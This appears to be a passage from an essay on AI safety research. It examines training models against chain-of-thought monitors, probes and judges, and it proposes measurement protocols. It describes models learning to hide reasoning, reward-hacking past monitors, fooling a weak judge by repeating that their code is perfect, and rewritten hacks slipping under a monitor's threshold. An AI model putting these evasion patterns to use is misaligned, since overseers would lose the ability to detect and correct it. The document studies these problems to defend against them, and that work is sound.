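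Similar incidents had happened before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists a separate error that exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It also lists Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on this. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this problem.

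Redwood suggests that reading the exact input to the reward code for 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of missing it in all 100 samples is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would catch an error affecting 0.01% of samples at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000 samples. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

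Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found the same kind of mistake. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the grading models had seen the written reasoning in 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that its score for how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

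The reviewer at Redwood thought this evidence removed about 80% of the added worry. The rest is hard to remove because a rare effect might not show up in either measurement. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in a million overall, and the grader marked it down only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals without visibly changing the average grade or the score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such mentions.

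These breaches show that companies can break a specific rule even when they employ people who care about it. But because the rule was specific, Anthropic could count the breaches, and outsiders could argue about how many samples would have been needed to catch them. No company could measure how often it had ignored a principle as general as Goodhart's law.

A company can also follow the rule and still lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Models may imitate the opaque reasoning of older models, and training on outputs alone can change what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research therefore advises against concentrating too much on the ban. One alternative is to require companies to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, whatever caused any decline. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that some safety researchers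 think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors had asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has released its tests and published the results in the documentation for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

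### The dispute over the ban

Some researchers would extend the ban. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, John Wentworth objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because such training also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

Nanda starts from the same observation, that all training for good behaviour uses some proxy, and draws the opposite conclusion. He sees no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but not on internals. He thinks whether developers should train on internals depends on facts that nobody has established yet, and that researchers should establish them. One can accept this argument for research without wanting any company to train its best model this way now.

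*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours using some proxies in training and reserving others for evaluation, and suggests that training against detectors may be safe if they are strong and varied enough. On a related view, the danger depends on how closely a detector captures the behaviour. If a probe for lying responds to a hedging tone that often accompanies lies, the model can drop the tone and keep lying. But if the probe responds to something the model needs in order to lie, such as its record of the true answer, the model can't hide this without becoming worse at lying. It is hard to show in advance which kind of probe one has. Accuracy on a test set isn't enough, because Wong and colleagues found that equally accurate monitors gave very different protection.

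The technical argument about probes is also unresolved. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues against the recent optimism about them. A commenter there argues, as *The Obfuscation Atlas* does, that a probe in the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations. Even if this is right, it may offer little reassurance, because Wong and colleagues saw activations shift anyway.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which a company could train on a model's internals if it ran its evaluations on the earlier version, from before that training, and kept that version as widely available as the new one. The paper argues by analogy with natural selection. Training for capability produces new bad habits, training against the detector removes those it catches, and after many cycles the surviving habits are the well-hidden ones. The proposal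 would preserve a model to inspect, but inspecting the old model can't reveal a fault that the later training introduced.

### Testing a model and training it

A developer who keeps a detector out of training will still use it to decide which models to release. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this is much safer than it sounds, and gives the following example.

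A hypothetical developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals its developers intend. Each idea has a 10% chance of producing one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model can make it pass. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, models that would have failed will probably change just enough to pass, so a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. MacDermott admits that this is a guess about how training behaves.

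Now suppose the developer trains each model without the test, applies the test at the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 9 of those pass too. Half the models that pass are therefore aligned. This follows from the assumptions because training did not push the misaligned models towards passing. However, only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

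Using a detector to choose among finished models favours those it wrongly passes, but only as often as such mistakes already occur, whereas training against the detector can produce more of them.

MacDermott accepts several limits. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass the test twice as often as the others, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is still only 2%. Real developers also look at earlier test scores when they choose what to try next, which brings them closer to training on the test. A commenter pointed out that the ideas may succeed or fail together.

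This last possibility can remove the whole benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will always end up with a model that passes, so the chance that it is aligned is 10% again. Most of the information is then in the number of failures. The chance is 50% if the first model passes, but about 1% if two models fail before one passes. A developer who reports only the model that passed leaves out the number of failures.

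*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to the sharp division because an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for alignment. Developers therefore have to choose which proxies to train on and which to hold back, and their choice affects both how well they can measure alignment later and how much retraining will cost.

### Held-out detectors also decay

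A detector held back from training can still become less accurate. Wong and colleagues trained against one judge and found that others became less accurate too. Experiments in 2026 extended this test to different kinds of monitor. Researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model the programming task from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, penalised it with one monitor at a time, and tracked the others. The monitors were two language-model judges, one weaker and one stronger, and two probes that read a frozen copy of the original model. Training against a probe made the judges clearly worse at separating cheating from honest work, and perhaps harmed them even more than it harmed the other probe. Training against the weaker judge made the probes worse. Training against the stronger judge seemed to improve most of the other monitors.

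The results come from one starting model and one task, with wide margins of error, so the particular pairings may not hold elsewhere. The researchers admit that they could not have predicted whether probes and judges would harm each other. A developer in the same position can't assume that a probe is safe just because only a language model supplied the reward.

The experiments also distinguished two ways a held-out detector can fail. Sometimes its scores for cheating fell, but it still ranked cheating above honest work. A developer can fix that by lowering the alarm threshold, if people label some fresh examples after training. In other runs, the ranking itself got worse. In one of these, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weaker judge, which was used in the reward, but not the stronger one. However, the stronger judge also rated honest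 solutions as more suspicious because they contained the same boasting, and in one version its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

In these runs the decay was usually gradual, so checking during training gives a better chance of noticing it than one check at the end. But a developer who checks often may be tempted to adjust the training each time the held-out score looks bad, which amounts to slowly training on that score.

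### Predictions made before the results

Around 2000, researchers running large clinical trials in the United States began to register them publicly in advance, including the main outcome they would measure. This removed their freedom to choose that outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

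Registration probably contributed, since a researcher who has registered an outcome can't easily swap it for one that turned out better. But other things also changed between the two periods. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos accounted for the difference.

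Psychologists have gone further with registered reports. A journal reviews the question and methods before the data exist, and promises to publish the article whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

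Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, and many of the reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody distrusted them. But only about half of the reports with original questions had positive results, so replication can't explain most of the gap. The choice of topics could still explain some of it. Even so, both findings suggest that changing the procedure can do more than another warning.

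In a study that trains against a detector, registering a prediction would also solve part of the hindsight problem, because readers would know what the researchers had expected. But it would not fix a bad measure. If Faal and Schmitt had registered Perspective's score as their main outcome, they would have reported the same success.

### A rule that people followed badly

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, shows how a good rule can become a formality. Researchers in this field have long known that a defence has to withstand an attacker who understands it and adapts to it. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and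 defeated six completely and one partly.

By 2020 most papers proposing new defences included an adaptive attack in their evaluations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 of these defences and broke all of them. This shows that researchers can run the required test but run it too weakly. The 13 were chosen for their teaching value, not at random, so the result doesn't show that all defences fail. Researchers who fail to break their own defence can publish it, so they have little incentive to try harder.

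Anthropic ran a similar test on its training monitor, which reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite the caught hacks to look less suspicious. With a single attempt, none of the tested hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor, so it calls this second test unrealistically hard. The second test is more relevant to a developer who does intend to train against a detector, because training also makes many attempts and reinforces the ones that work.

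### A protocol for one hallucination reward

The invented fabrication example shows what a full set of precautions might look like. Before training, 22% of all the model's answers contain a fabrication, compared with 2.5% of the answers that pass the detector, which is a probe. Another part of the reward favours confident, specific answers, and the developer plans to train for 1,000 rounds of 256 answers each.

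Before training starts, people check 300 answers that the probe passes and 100 that it flags. They should find seven or eight fabrications among the 300. Suppose most of these are exact dates or figures attached to real people. The developer then has a reason to expect this kind of evasion and can make a written prediction: "By round 1,000, at least 10% of the answers the probe passes will contain a fabrication, mostly exact dates and figures." The developer also writes that a rate below 5% would count against the prediction, and deposits the text somewhere that records the date.

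**The independent measure.** The checkers look up each claim in reference works and original documents. They don't use the automatic search system that labelled the probe's training data. They also don't see the probe's score or which round an answer came from. A second person repeats 100 of the checks so the developer knows how often two careful people disagree.

A suitable held-out detector would work on a different principle from the probe. For example, it could collect ten answers to the same question and measure how much their details differ, because models often invent different details each time. This method needs no labels, so it can't inherit the probe's labelling errors. Training could still teach the model to repeat the same false date ten times, and the detector would then miss the fabrication. The developer runs the detector every 50 rounds. A sudden change in its score leads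 to an extra human check, but a reassuring score never replaces a human check. The fresh human labels also show whether the detector still ranks fabricated answers above honest ones.

**The sampling plan.** At $4 per check, the whole plan looks like this:

| Stage | What people check | Checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 passed answers and 100 flagged ones | 400 | $1,600 |
| After rounds 100, 250, 500 and 750 | 100 passed answers each time | 400 | $1,600 |
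| After round 1,000 | 300 passed answers, and 100 pairs of old and new answers | 400 | $1,600 |
| During the run | A second opinion on earlier checks | 100 | $400 |

The total is $5,200, about half a per cent of what human labels for the whole run would cost. The 100 pairs test for over-suppression, because a model that has become vague or evasive could pass every other check. For each pair, checkers see an old and a new answer to the same question and pick the one that answers it better. The developer treats 60 or more wins for the old answers as a failure, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the old and new answers were equally good.

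The developer stops the run if any of the four checks during training finds seven or more fabrications in 100 passed answers. At the starting rate of 2.5%, this happens in about 1.3% of checks, so a run whose rate stays there has about a 5% chance of a false alarm over all four. A single check will catch a rise to 10% about 88% of the time, but a rise to 5% only 23% of the time. That low detection rate is one reason the sample at the end is larger. Eight fabrications among the final 300 answers would put the true rate between roughly 1% and 5%, far below the original 22%.

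Someone other than the person who hopes to publish the method should have the authority to stop the run. A developer who has found seven fabrications could easily decide that one of them was a matter of interpretation.

After stopping a run, it would be better to remove the cause, here the reward for sounding confident, and start again with a new written prediction. Researchers may be tempted instead to add the newly found fabrications to the probe's training data and continue, but that would make the human check part of the training, and the next check would need new questions and probably a new kind of search. The final publication should include the number of stopped runs, for the same reason that MacDermott's developer should count the models that failed.

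All of this evaluates only one trained model. Results can vary a lot from run to run, so a claim about the method would need several runs. The checks before training only have to be done once, so each additional run would cost about $3,600.
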